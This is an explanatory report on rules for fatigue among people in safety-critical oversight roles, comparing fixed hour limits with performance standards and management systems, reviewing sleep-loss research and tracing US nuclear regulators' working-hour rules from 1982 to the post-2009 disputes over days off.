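# Fixed hour limits or performance standards for people in safety-critical oversight roles

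## The two kinds of rule, and what fatigue does to people on watch

Working-time rules for safety-critical jobs, where a mistake could kill or injure others, limit how long people may work or how tired they may be. They apply to reactor operators, airline crews, air traffic controllers, truck drivers and, in many countries, hospital doctors. There are two main kinds of rule. One sets a maximum number of hours on duty and a minimum number of hours of rest. The other sets a required result, such as staff who stay alert, and lets the organisation that runs the plant or airline (the operator) decide how to achieve it, but requires the operator to show that it has done so.

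Many of these people work in oversight roles, where their main task is to watch a system or other workers and step in when something goes wrong. The standard example is a reactor operator at a control panel. Airport screeners who check X-ray images of bags also do this kind of work, and companies that build AI systems now have people monitoring them.

Oversight is hard to regulate because on most days nothing goes wrong. A rested watcher and an exhausted one will leave identical logs after a quiet night, since neither had anything to miss. The difference becomes visible only when something does go wrong, which may be years later. Much of the disagreement over hour limits and performance standards stems from this problem.

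### Four kinds of rule

In practice, regulators have more than two tools. A fixed limit, or prescriptive limit, is the maximum hours or minimum rest that a rule-maker sets. For instance, American federal rules require truck drivers to take 10 consecutive hours off duty before driving, and then allow at most 11 hours of driving. An inspector can check compliance with a logbook and a clock.

A performance standard sets a required result without saying how to achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give the example of a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, with no instruction on how to stay below it. The equivalent for fatigue would be to require that everyone on watch be alert enough to do the job.

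Under a required management system, the operator must study its own hazards, write procedures to deal with them and, usually, follow those procedures. After an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators looked for a new approach to chemical safety. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule that requires firms to analyse what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by risk, and write operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies. Firms must certify the procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. Some airlines run similar systems, called fatigue risk management systems, in which they measure fatigue and adjust their rosters with a regulator's approval.

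Guidance is recommended practice that isn't enforceable on its own. For example, American food regulators publish guides to writing the hazard plans that meat and poultry plants must have. The guides include sample hazards and responses, but plants don't have to use them.

A regulator measures the result under a performance standard, but under a management system it reads plans and records to check whether the operator does what it wrote down, and it may never learn whether anyone was safer. People often class management systems as "performance-based" too, because both kinds of rule leave the operator free to choose its methods. Regulators also commonly combine the two. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, requires hazard plans from meat plants and sets limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

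### When a number is the better choice

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that the choice between the two is partly a matter of timing. A regulator sets a rule's content before anyone acts, while a court or an inspector settles a standard's content afterwards, by deciding whether what somebody did was reasonable. Working out the right conduct costs money either way. The regulator pays once, in advance, for a rule, whereas under a standard everyone who must obey it pays, and the adjudicator pays again in each dispute.

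Let F be the cost of working out a good rule, v the cost of working out what a standard requires on one occasion, and n the number of occasions. If looking up the rule costs almost nothing, the rule is cheaper whenever F is less than n × v. A large plant fills thousands of similar shifts a year, so n is large, which favours a rule, whereas an emergency that comes once in a decade favours a standard. Kaplow adds that when people can easily learn in advance what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose meaning they will discover later. Other economists have since pointed out that operators know their own costs and regulators don't, and that a standard gives operators room to exploit this advantage.

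People often complain that numerical limits catch the wrong people. Under a 12-hour limit, a well-slept engineer must go home after hour 12, while a colleague who slept for three hours can keep working in hour two. Kaplow also addresses this problem, by distinguishing when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A rule fixed in advance can still be complicated. It can set different limits for day and night shifts, or count hours over several weeks. So the crudeness of a particular number is at least as much a reason to find a better number as to use a standard.

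Coglianese and Lazer start from what the regulator can find out. They ask how costly it is to measure the result, or a close proxy for it, and how similar the regulated firms are across sites and over time. Their framework is roughly as follows.

| | Firms alike, methods stable | Firms differ, or methods keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Fixed requirement or performance standard | Performance standard |
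| **Result costly to measure** | Fixed requirement | Management system |

Accidents are the result everyone cares about when people on watch are fatigued, but they are too rare to serve as a measure. Coglianese and Lazer make the same observation about chemical plants, where no laboratory test exists for safe handling and the event to avoid was already improbable. Oversight roles therefore belong in the bottom row, unless someone finds a good proxy. One candidate is a reaction-time test at the start of a shift. Another is the seeded test, in which a supervisor slips a known problem into real work to see whether the watcher catches it.

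Choosing between a fixed requirement and a performance standard is harder. Control rooms, cockpits and hospital wards have little in common as workplaces, but the people in all of them get tired, and their need for sleep changes little from year to year. On average, then, they are unusually alike in the way a fixed requirement needs. Laboratory sleep studies are needed to show how far this holds for individuals.

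Management systems also have a weakness, which Coglianese and Lazer model as a two-stage decision in which a firm chooses whether to make a plan and then whether to carry it out. A firm that makes no plan expects to pay a penalty P₁. Planning costs Cₚ and reveals M, the firm's private gain or loss from carrying out the plan. If the firm shelves the plan, it expects a penalty P₂. Without penalties, a firm plans only if its expected gain, E(M), exceeds Cₚ, and carries out the plan only if M is positive. Private gain is sometimes enough to make firms act. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them, and about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of their projects, presumably because using less saved money.

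Fatigue is a less promising case. An honest study of fatigue in a control room may well conclude that the plant needs another crew, which makes M a large negative number for the firm, even after counting the savings from fewer errors and resignations. The regulator then has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation. But once firms know that they must act on whatever they find, E(M) falls, and they have a reason to look less hard or to hide what they saw. A regulator that relies on an operator's own fatigue data therefore needs access to the data and staff who can interpret it.

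### One long day, and many short nights

Acute fatigue is the impairment that follows one long spell of work or wakefulness. Cumulative fatigue builds over days or weeks of too little sleep, so a person can start a shift already very tired. A daily limit on hours addresses only acute fatigue. A rule that addresses cumulative fatigue needs minimum rest, days off, or a limit on average hours over several weeks. Alertness also varies with the body clock and is lowest between roughly 2 and 6 a.m., a period called the circadian low.

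Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, expressed the impairment from acute fatigue in terms of impairment from alcohol, a measure that legislators already understood. They reported that moderate fatigue impaired performance more than the blood alcohol level that the law forbids. In a separate Australian experiment, 39 transport workers and army personnel stayed awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, drank measured doses of alcohol up to a blood concentration of about 0.1 per cent. Half of them did the alcohol test first. After 17 to 19 hours awake, performance on most tests was as impaired as at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent, a common legal limit for drivers. On some tests, responses were up to 50 per cent slower than at that concentration.

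It is less clear when a sleepless person reaches the equivalent of 0.1 per cent. The Australian data pointed to 18 to 20 hours awake. Another experiment, with hourly tests, put it at 20 to 25 hours depending on the task, and two of its six performance measures did not fall significantly with wakefulness. In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) objected that the earlier comparisons used a poor statistic to express the change, and that people improve at a test by repeating it, which makes before-and-after scores harder to interpret.

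The Australian experiment also mixed the effects of time awake with those of time of day. The 17th to 19th hours awake fell between about 10.30 p.m. and just after midnight, as the circadian low approached. This hardly matters for people on night shifts, who face both together anyway, but it does matter for a legal limit of 17 hours awake that would apply around the clock.

Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) reported the best-known experiment on cumulative fatigue in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*. They randomly assigned healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights. In a companion experiment, volunteers went three nights without sleep. The two experiments had 48 participants in total, all of whom stayed in the laboratory under continuous monitoring so that the researchers could rule out extra sleep or caffeine. Several earlier studies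 that reported little harm from short nights could not rule these out because they had not kept their subjects in the laboratory.

The four-hour and six-hour groups got worse at every task as the days went by, and the four-hour group declined more. By the end, the four-hour group performed as badly on two of the tasks as people who had gone two nights without any sleep. The six-hour group ended at about the level of one lost night, a serious deficit for a sleep pattern that many people would call normal.

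Van Dongen and colleagues also fitted a model to the lapses, the moments when a subject fails to respond in time. Lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total hours spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day (standard error 0.73). Someone who sleeps for six hours is awake for 18, which is 2.16 over the threshold, and 14 such days add up to about 30 excess hours. With four hours' sleep, the total is about 58. A person who skips one night and stays up until the following evening has been awake for 40 hours, 24 of them over the threshold, and skipping two nights raises the excess to 48. The six-hour total is therefore equivalent to a bit more than one lost night and the four-hour total to a bit more than two, close to what the tests showed. Changing the threshold by one standard error moves the six-hour total by about ten hours in either direction, so the threshold is too uncertain for a roster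 to rely on its second decimal place.

The most important result for the choice between rules may be that the volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness jumped when the short nights began and then rose only a little, while their performance kept getting worse. The ratings did not reliably differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups. Goel, Rao and colleagues reviewed experiments of this type and also concluded that people can develop severe deficits without being fully aware of them. In a week-long experiment with restricted sleep, however, ratings and performance followed broadly the same course, with the ratings about a day ahead. Perhaps feeling tired is a fair guide to performance only for the first week. Either way, a performance standard that amounts to asking staff whether they feel fit for duty is least reliable for the people who have been short of sleep longest.

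These were young, healthy volunteers doing laboratory tasks, and the effect could be smaller in a control room with experienced staff and coffee. It will also vary from person to person. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, argue that vulnerability to sleep loss is a stable trait. They cite an earlier study that deprived the same people of sleep twice, in which the size of the swing in self-rated vigour correlated at 0.95 between the two occasions. Self-ratings are a doubtful measure, as noted above, but this does show that people are consistent in them. Any single limit will then be too loose for some staff and needlessly tight for others.

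Recovery is the least settled part. In the week-long experiment, people appeared to need two full nights of sleep to get back to normal. Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023) write that researchers still do not fully understand how the impairment builds up and fades. In their own study, people slept four hours a day for two five-day spells, separated by one day on which the amount of sleep varied. That schedule is close to a working week with one day off, so the question matters in practice to anyone drafting a rule on rest days.

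### Getting worse at watching

Well-rested people also get worse at watching within a single shift. The longer they watch, the less likely they are to detect a rare signal, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, prompted by the problems of British radar operators. His subjects watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. The sessions lasted two hours, and detection had dropped noticeably after the first half-hour.

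The decrement, or decline in performance during a watch, is distinct from the level at which a person starts, so someone who starts poorly may still hold steady. At least one experiment has found that alcohol both lowers overall performance and changes the rate of decline. Sleep loss could plausibly do the same, but the alcohol result does not establish that.

Researchers disagree about why detections fall. One explanation is that sustained watching is hard mental work and people run short of the attention it needs. Another is that it is so monotonous that the mind wanders. A third is that watchers see as well as ever but become less willing to report a signal because they have learnt that signals are rare. False alarms help distinguish this third explanation from the other two. If they fall along with correct detections, the watcher has become more cautious. If they stay level or rise while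 detections fall, the watcher has become less able to see the signal.

The remedy depends on which account is right. More rest may help someone who has run short of attention, while someone who has stopped expecting signals may do better with more of them, including planted ones. In either case, a 12-hour daily maximum does little about a decline that sets in within half an hour. Addressing it requires a change of task or a limit on continuous time at the screen, which some authorities impose on baggage screeners.

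### What a ten-hour break buys

The break required by a minimum-rest rule has to cover travel, meals and washing as well as sleep. If the journey takes 45 minutes each way, two meals take an hour in all, and washing and dressing take half an hour, those activities use three hours. A 10-hour break then leaves seven hours for sleep, and an 8-hour break leaves five. By law, American truck drivers must have ten hours off before a full day's driving, and bus drivers must have eight.

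| Time for travel, meals and washing | Sleep left from a 10-hour break | Sleep left from an 8-hour break |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 hours (half an hour more travel each way) | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 hours (an hour more travel each way) | 5 hours | 3 hours |

The overhead stays the same, so any cut in the break comes entirely out of sleep. Cutting the break from ten hours to eight shortens it by 20 per cent, but it shortens sleep by 29 per cent in the top row and 40 per cent in the bottom one. The middle row matches the two short doses in the two-week experiment, so staff with that journey would end a fortnight roughly as impaired as after one lost night of sleep under the ten-hour rule, or two under the eight-hour rule. For the three-hour case, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes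 an experiment in which 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a day in bed for a week. In the three-hour group, reactions slowed, and lapses (responses that took more than half a second) increased steadily through all seven days.

All of this assumes that people sleep for the whole of the time available, which is optimistic, especially for a break that starts at eight in the morning. Daytime sleep runs against the body clock and tends to be shorter, and the person is then back on watch for the next circadian low. Under a plain 10-hour minimum, that break counts the same as a night at home.

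It also ignores anything the operator does to reduce the overhead. Staff at a remote plant with beds and a canteen on site might get seven hours of sleep in an 8-hour break, while staff with a long commute to another plant get six hours in a 10-hour break. Only the remote plant would violate a 10-hour minimum, even though its staff sleep longer.

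## American nuclear plants, 1982 to 2008: guidelines that managers could waive

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has set numerical limits on working hours since the early 1980s. Until the NRC's 2008 rule, the limits for most staff were guidelines. Plant managers could approve exceptions themselves, and some plants approved thousands a year.

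The NRC took up the subject after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in the early hours of 28 March 1979. Lochbaum, then a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes in *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* (2016) that fatigue did not cause the accident. But the accident drew attention to operators' mistakes, and in 1980 the NRC recommended stricter limits on hours than those it later settled on.

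### The 1982 guidelines

Eisenhut (1982), in *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, sent the NRC's new policy to every plant in February 1982. Staff in safety-related jobs should work no more than 16 hours straight, 16 hours in any 24, 24 in any 48, or 72 in any seven days, and should have at least eight hours off between work periods. Shift handovers didn't count towards the hours worked, but they could cut into the break and reduce the five hours or so of sleep that eight hours off allows.

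A revised version followed in June as Generic Letter 82-12. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, the letter added the aim of an 8-hour day and a 40-hour week during normal operation. It also extended the overtime guidelines, originally meant for unforeseen problems, to outages, which are long shutdowns for refuelling and major maintenance.

None of the hour limits covered more than a week, so someone could work six 12-hour shifts a week for months without exceeding them. Only a general instruction to employ enough people to avoid heavy routine overtime discouraged this. *Recommendations for NRC Policy on Shift Scheduling and Overtime* (Lewis, 1985), a study for the NRC, proposed additions to the policy, including a yearly limit of 2,260 hours, or about 43 a week, but the policy never included a yearly limit.

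The plant manager, a deputy or someone more senior could authorise a deviation from the guidelines in "very unusual circumstances". The main consideration was supposed to be that a significant loss of effectiveness was highly unlikely. The manager had to document the decision but didn't need the NRC's approval.

The NRC gave the guidelines some legal weight by asking operators to write them into their technical specifications, the part of a plant's licence that sets operating conditions. By 2001 all but three reactor units had such provisions. Many barred "routine deviation" from the guidelines. Neither that phrase nor "very unusual circumstances" had a numerical definition, so an inspector who objected to a plant's overtime first had to argue about what the words meant.

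Inspectors found problems at several plants. The NRC's *Nuclear Plant Staff Working Hours* (1991) describes an event at Braidwood, in Illinois, in October 1990, when technical staff were running two tests on one cooling system at the same time. They opened one valve before fully closing another, and about 620 gallons of hot reactor coolant escaped, spraying three workers. The inspection team named fatigue from excessive overtime as a main contributor. At Zion, also in Illinois, operations staff regularly exceeded the guidelines, though auditors couldn't connect the overtime to any particular error. At Sequoyah, in Tennessee, inspectors checked one week's records and found 23 badly documented breaches of the overtime limits and five approvals that managers had written afterwards. Callaway, in Missouri, had issued a single authorisation for all of a contractor's staff on safety-related work.

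### A performance standard with nothing to measure

From 1989 the NRC also had something like a performance standard for fatigue. Its fitness-for-duty rule, a response to reports of drug use at plants, required operators to provide reasonable assurance that staff were not "mentally or physically impaired from any cause". The NRC interpreted this to include fatigue.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking About Working Hour Limits* (2000) enclosed an earlier report by the group on how the guidelines had worked in practice. When members of the public raised fatigue during the drafting of the 1989 rule, the NRC replied that sound management could be expected to do more than prescriptive regulation. The agency then left fatigue out of its instructions for inspecting fitness-for-duty programmes. By contrast, plants ran 296,625 drug and alcohol tests in 1996 and 1997,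 and fewer than 1 per cent were positive.

The group read that figure as proof that the drug rule worked, which is hard to judge without an earlier figure for comparison. The difference in enforcement is clearer. The duty to keep staff unimpaired covered tiredness as well as drugs and alcohol, but inspectors could check compliance only for drugs and alcohol. A laboratory can measure alcohol in a sample and compare it with the NRC's limit of 0.04 per cent for access to a plant, but the NRC had no equivalent test for tiredness.

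### A reactor operator's petition

In September 1999 Barry Quigley, a senior reactor operator at an Illinois plant, petitioned the NRC for enforceable limits. The industry was adjusting to competitive electricity markets, and he argued that fewer people were working longer hours as a result.

According to the NRC's published notice, Quigley proposed limits of 60 hours in a week and 108 hours in two weeks while a plant was running, rising to 72 hours in a week and 132 hours in two weeks during an outage. The 108-hour limit allows nine 12-hour shifts, five in one week and four in the other. People on 8-hour shifts could work 13 shifts in two weeks, which guarantees one day off in 14. A yearly cap would eventually limit shift workers to about 2,500 hours, 20 per cent above a standard year of 2,080. The limits would follow each person across sites and employers, so a contractor's hours during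 one plant's outage would still count at the next plant.

He also wanted to ban 16-hour shifts that ran into the hours between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. His example was a shift from 3 p.m. to 7 a.m., which the 1982 guidelines allowed. A worker who gets up at 8 a.m. after a good night's sleep has trouble napping before that shift because he isn't tired yet, so by the end of it he has been awake for almost 24 hours.

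Quigley replaced "very unusual circumstances" with a list of events that would suspend the limits, such as a declared emergency, a shutdown for severe weather or a large unplanned change in power. The list explicitly excluded efforts to avoid a shutdown that the plant's licence required. Quigley also exempted the extra hour when the clocks go back in autumn.

Quigley's harder task was to show that fatigue was causing problems. The NRC's chairman had told a congressman in May 1999 that few significant events could be attributed to fatigue. Quigley agreed but thought that people were failing to record it as a cause. He searched an NRC database of human errors for 1996 to 1998. NRC inspection reports listed 59 cases of excessive overtime or acute fatigue, while the operators' event reports listed three. For frequent overtime or cumulative fatigue, the counts were 28 and none. Part of the gap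 may exist because inspectors can report excessive overtime even when nothing went wrong, whereas operators file event reports only after an event.

The database also held 9,725 entries, almost 30 per cent of the total, for poor work practices, weak decisions, failures to check one's own work and lapses of attention. Only 90 entries named fatigue, less than 1 per cent as many. Federal accident investigators had found fatigue in 21 to 33 per cent of consequential transport accidents, depending on the mode, and Quigley thought it highly unlikely that nuclear plants were so different. The comparison is loose, because it compares serious road and rail accidents with minor lapses in a plant, but it suggests that the official count was too low.

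His second argument was that the NRC had acted before without waiting for proof of harm. In 1987 it ordered both reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, to shut down after inspectors learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It did so without waiting for proof that the sleeping had caused an event. It had also required drug testing without waiting for drugs to cause accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists made the same point about equipment, noting that few events had ever required a plant's emergency cooling system or containment building, yet nobody proposed removing them.

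### The industry's case

The NRC received 176 letters about the petition, of which 157 supported a rule. Plant operators, a law firm that represented several of them, and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), opposed it. They argued that the licence conditions and the fitness-for-duty rule were already adequate, and that the industry's performance data showed no need for more regulation. They also said that a new rule would cost too much to pass the NRC's backfit test, which requires the agency to show that a new requirement for existing plants would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. That is difficult to show when almost no fatigue accidents have been recorded.

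The NEI surveyed its members in the summer of 2000 and presented the results at a public meeting that September. *Summary of September 14, 2000, Meeting with Stakeholders on NRC's Reassessment* (Wen, 2000) records that James Davis of the NEI divided the number of deviations at each site by the number of operators there. The result was small at most sites, and he concluded that the data didn't support regulatory action. He conceded that maintenance staff had some of the highest numbers, but said nobody could calculate a reliable average for them because sites had counted contractors together with other workers.

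NRC staff objected that, without the distribution, nobody could tell whether the average described a typical operator. David Desaulniers, the NRC's specialist on the subject, added that fatigue affects a particular person at a particular time, so averaging over people or months is not meaningful. An average of two deviations per operator could mean that 100 operators had two each, or that ten had 20 each and 90 had none.

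Davis also suggested that hours might not be the main source of fatigue, and that limiting time on especially tiring tasks could be worthwhile. Desaulniers agreed that the task matters but said time awake and time of day usually matter more. The vigilance decrement gives Davis some support, but it has little bearing on whether a 16-hour night shift is safe.

Some of the resistance came from workers. Lochbaum, who attended many of the NRC's meetings, recalls that the Professional Reactor Operator Society and the electrical workers' union worried about lost overtime pay. They warned that members might take second jobs to replace it, in which case limiting their hours at the plant would not have given them more sleep. The operators' society also complained that the existing limit of 24 hours in two days kept people on 12-hour shifts from swapping even an hour with a colleague.

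### What the staff told the commissioners in 2001

*Fatigue of Workers at Nuclear Power Plants* (Travers, 2001), also known as SECY-01-0113, gave the NRC's commissioners the staff's assessment of the 1982 policy in June 2001. It drew on the same NEI survey. About a third of the respondents were approving more than 1,000 deviations a year, and as many as 7,500, an average of more than 20 a day, although outages produced most of the large totals. Some sites approved very few. Only about half of the surveyed sites had supplied data on deviations and overtime, so conditions nationally could have been better or worse.

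The overtime figures were consistent with this. At 8 of the 36 sites that provided data, more than 20 per cent of the staff covered by the policy worked over 600 hours of overtime a year. That much overtime raises a 40-hour week to an average of about 51.5 hours. Across all the sites that reported, the share of staff above 600 hours rose from 7 per cent in 1997 to 11 per cent in 1999. Among licensed operators, who work at the reactor controls, it rose from 13 per cent to more than 16 per cent.

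Travers reported that the licence conditions and the fitness-for-duty rule were largely advisory on hours and fatigue, with terms open to broad interpretation, and that the NRC could not enforce them effectively. Coverage also varied, and at least two sites didn't apply the limits to any maintenance staff. The NRC had stopped its routine inspections of working hours when it adopted a new system that focused on plants with signs of poor performance. NRC staff compared the guidelines with existing and proposed limits in six other American and Canadian industries and with those for nuclear workers in eight other countries, and found that the NRC's guidelines, taken together, were the least restrictive.

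The staff found only a limited number of events attributed to fatigue, and the total number of events had been falling for several years. An earlier review had found that automatic safety systems or other barriers were available in every fatigue case. But event reports often lacked the detail needed to identify fatigue, and investigators can document inattention or a poor decision without being able to prove objectively that fatigue caused it. The staff concluded that nobody could report the number of fatigue events with certainty. Quigley's estimate and the industry's reassurance are therefore both uncertain.

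They therefore relied on research into impairment. Studies in a broad range of industries suggested that fatigue from long working hours, such as shifts of more than 12 hours, could raise the probability of human error to more than two or three times normal. When the staff put increases of that size into models of a plant's core damage risk, preliminary results showed that the risk could rise substantially. If each error becomes three times as likely, an accident that requires two independent errors becomes nine times as likely.

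The calculation depends on how often people are that tired. If fatigue triples the error rate during a tenth of working hours, the average rate rises by only 20 per cent. The staff acknowledged that they had not yet worked out how often fatigue would have such effects, or on which tasks. The assessment therefore gave good reason to think the risk was worth regulating, but it did not estimate how many accidents a rule would prevent.

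Travers recommended granting the petition in part. The staff thought Quigley's limits could reasonably be expected to work but wanted a more flexible rule that focused on the riskiest jobs. Quigley's proposal, for instance, covered engineers whose calculations two other people would check. The eventual rule covered mainly people whose mistakes could have immediate consequences, such as operators and maintenance workers.

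### Group averages for guards

While the NRC was preparing that rule, the attacks of 11 September 2001 sharply increased the hours of security officers at nuclear plants. The NRC (2003) responded in April 2003 with an order that took effect immediately. It limited each officer to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and required breaks of at least ten hours. Operators could still approve deviations, but only for circumstances they could not have foreseen or controlled, and only after someone with training in fatigue had assessed the officer.

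The order also limited the whole group's average hours, over periods of up to six weeks, to 48 a week in normal operation and 60 during planned outages. No group limit applied at first during an unplanned outage or a raised threat level, though operators generally had to start reducing hours after 90 days. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, welcomed the averages. The commissioners were less sure, and when they approved the order they told the staff to be ready to change it if the averages proved ineffective or counterproductive (Vietti-Cook, 2003, *Staff Requirements*).

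A group average does force an operator to employ enough people. Guarding one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires 3.5 guards at an average of 48 hours but only 2.3 if everyone works the individual maximum of 72. It does not control how the operator divides the hours among those guards. Suppose that a share x of the force works 72 hours a week and everyone else works 40. The group meets the limit when

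72x + 40(1 − x) = 48,

which gives x = 1/4. A quarter of the guards can therefore work 72-hour weeks for the whole averaging period while the operator complies with both limits. At the outage limit of 60 hours, the share rises to 62.5 per cent.

To stop operators from lowering the average by counting people on long leave, the NRC excluded anyone who had worked less than 75 per cent of their normal hours. But a guard who worked 30 of 40 scheduled hours still counted. If everyone outside the overworked group worked 30 hours, 43 per cent of the force could work 72-hour weeks without the average exceeding the 48-hour limit.

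The Patriot-News' *NRC approves work-hour limits for some plant workers* (2007) reported that some guards at Three Mile Island had worked 72 hours a week for six consecutive weeks in 2006. Six 12-hour shifts leave 12 hours between them, which in principle allows time to sleep, but the risk of fatigue is greater on nights, with only one day a week to catch up. In 2005, the plant had cited three night-shift guards for sleeping or inattention, which colleagues blamed on compulsory overtime. "Groups don't get tired. People do," Lochbaum told the newspaper. NRC staff had made much the same point to the NEI in 2000.

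### Why the NRC made a rule

In 2005 the NRC proposed a rule that again included collective limits. After public comment, the staff replaced them with a minimum number of days off for each person. Reyes sent that version to the commissioners in *Final Rulemaking—10 CFR Part 26—Fitness-for-Duty Programs* (2006), and they approved it in April 2007. The NRC published the rule on 31 March 2008. Its limits are enforceable, have narrower grounds for waivers, and have applied at plants since 2009.

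The main official reason for the fatigue provisions was enforcement. The NRC (2011) later described their purpose as "clear and enforceable requirements", a phrase from Quigley's petition. The 2001 assessment had shown that managers could treat exceptions as routine and that inspectors lacked firm grounds to object. The staff also wanted the same level of assurance at every plant, which they could not get from licence conditions that differed from site to site.

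The agency also had to satisfy its backfit test, and Reyes reported that the analysis supported the rule. During drafting, the staff considered making it easier to waive the limits for work on shut-down reactors, partly because plants had long exceeded recommended schedules with few recorded consequences. They decided against it, citing the 2001 warning that low counts of fatigue events could prove little. They kept the requirement for days off during outages because it was the best-supported way to prevent cumulative fatigue.

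## American nuclear plants since 2009: enforceable limits and the moves to loosen them

Plants had to comply with the fatigue provisions of the 2008 rule, known as Subpart I of Part 26, by 1 October 2009. Within a year the industry had asked the NRC to replace the provisions on days off, and in 2011 the agency gave plants an alternative to those provisions. It has also lifted some of the limits for particular plants, and in 2026 it proposed to relax the rule further.

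### Hours, breaks and days off

The main provision is *§ 26.205 Work hours* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It limits certain staff in operations, chemistry, radiation protection, the fire brigade, maintenance and security to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. The 1982 guidelines set the same limits, except that they allowed only 24 hours in any 48. The extra two hours let people on 12-hour shifts stay late for a colleague, which the operators' society had complained they couldn't do.

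Staff must have at least 10 hours off between work periods, up from eight, though eight is still allowed when a crew is changing schedules. They must also have a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. A 34-hour break that starts at 7 p.m. on Friday ends at 5 a.m. on Sunday and includes two nights, but one that starts at 7 a.m. on Friday, after a night shift, ends at 5 p.m. on Saturday and includes only one.

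Meal breaks count as work unless the person has a real opportunity and a suitable place to sleep. Shift handovers, unannounced emergency drills and short phone calls at home don't count. Plants add up only the hours worked for the same company, so a second job doesn't count. On a plain reading, neither does a contractor's work on a recent outage at another company's plant. Quigley had wanted the limits to carry over when people moved between sites.

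To control cumulative fatigue, the 2008 rule set a minimum number of days off per week, averaged over a shift cycle of up to six weeks. The minimum depends on the job and shift length. The last column below shows the most hours a week someone could average by working only normal shifts.

| Staff | Shift length | Days off per week | Most hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 hours | 1 | 48 |
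| All | 10 hours | 2 | 50 |
| Operations, chemistry, radiation protection, fire brigade | 12 hours | 2.5 | 54 |
| Maintenance | 12 hours | 2 | 60 |
| Security | 12 hours | 3 | 48 |

Over six weeks, or 42 days, the reactor operators in the third row have 15 days off. They work 12-hour shifts on the other 27, for a total of 324 hours, or 54 a week.

A day off is a calendar day on which the person doesn't start a shift. A guard who finishes a night shift at 7 a.m. on Tuesday and starts the next at 7 p.m. on Wednesday has therefore had Tuesday off.

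Different days-off rules apply to staff working on an outage during its first 60 days, and they give maintenance workers the least protection from cumulative fatigue. Maintenance workers need only one day off in any seven. This adds nothing for those on 12-hour shifts, because a seventh shift would bring their total to 84 hours, over the existing 72-hour limit. They can therefore work 72 hours a week for more than eight weeks. Reactor operators must have three days off in each 15-day block, which allows about 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts, and guards must have four, which allows about 62.

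### Waivers and fatigue assessments

Plants still grant their own waivers, as they granted deviations under the old guidelines, but on narrower grounds. The eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* requires a shift manager or senior site manager to determine that the waiver is necessary to prevent or mitigate a condition adverse to safety, or to maintain security, so an outage running behind schedule does not justify a waiver on its own.

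A supervisor with training in fatigue must then assess the person face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The supervisor must consider at least the past 14 days of work, the time of day, and whether tiredness could affect safety-related tasks. The plant must record its reasons. Callaway's single authorisation for a contractor's whole staff and Sequoyah's retroactive approvals would be clear violations today. The limits don't apply during a declared emergency.

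If someone working under a waiver says they are too tired to work safely, the plant must immediately take them off covered duties, unless another regulation requires them to stay at their post, in which case the plant must find a replacement. Plants must also assess fatigue when someone appears impaired on duty and after certain accidents or errors. The colleague who noticed the signs of impairment can't carry out the assessment. After an event that happens under a waiver, the manager who approved the waiver can't assess the person who was working under it.

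Staying within the hour limits doesn't prove that someone is fit for duty. Section 26.205(c) requires plants to schedule work with the aim of preventing impairment from the length, frequency or order of shifts. Section 26.211(d), in the 2013 edition of the NRC's regulations, forbids a plant to conclude that fatigue hasn't impaired someone solely because their hours, breaks and days off met the limits.

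Each year, plants must also review the hours and performance of anyone who averaged more than 54 hours a week over a shift cycle, received more than one waiver or had a fatigue assessment. They must judge whether they have enough staff and correct any problems they find. Subpart I therefore combines fixed limits, a required result and a management system.

Like the 1989 duty to keep staff unimpaired, the required result is weak because nobody has a test for it. But inspectors no longer have to rely on it to object to a 20-hour shift. They need it only for rosters that stay within every limit but could still exhaust people.

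### The dispute over days off

In August 2010 Erik Erb, a security officer at the Nine Mile Point plant, petitioned the NRC to reduce the compulsory days off for guards on 12-hour shifts, with the support of 91 security officers. The NEI filed a broader petition in September. The NRC's official notice of that petition, *Anthony R. Pietrangelo on Behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute* (2010), summarises the NEI's complaint that the rules on days off were too complex and inflexible, and had side effects that diminished the rule's safety benefits.

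The side effects included difficulty keeping crews together, holding meetings of off-duty shift managers, and calling in the person who knew most about a fault. A limit on hours accommodates such cases more easily than a minimum number of days off. If a shift manager comes in for a two-hour meeting, only two hours count toward an hours limit, but the whole day may no longer count as a day off.

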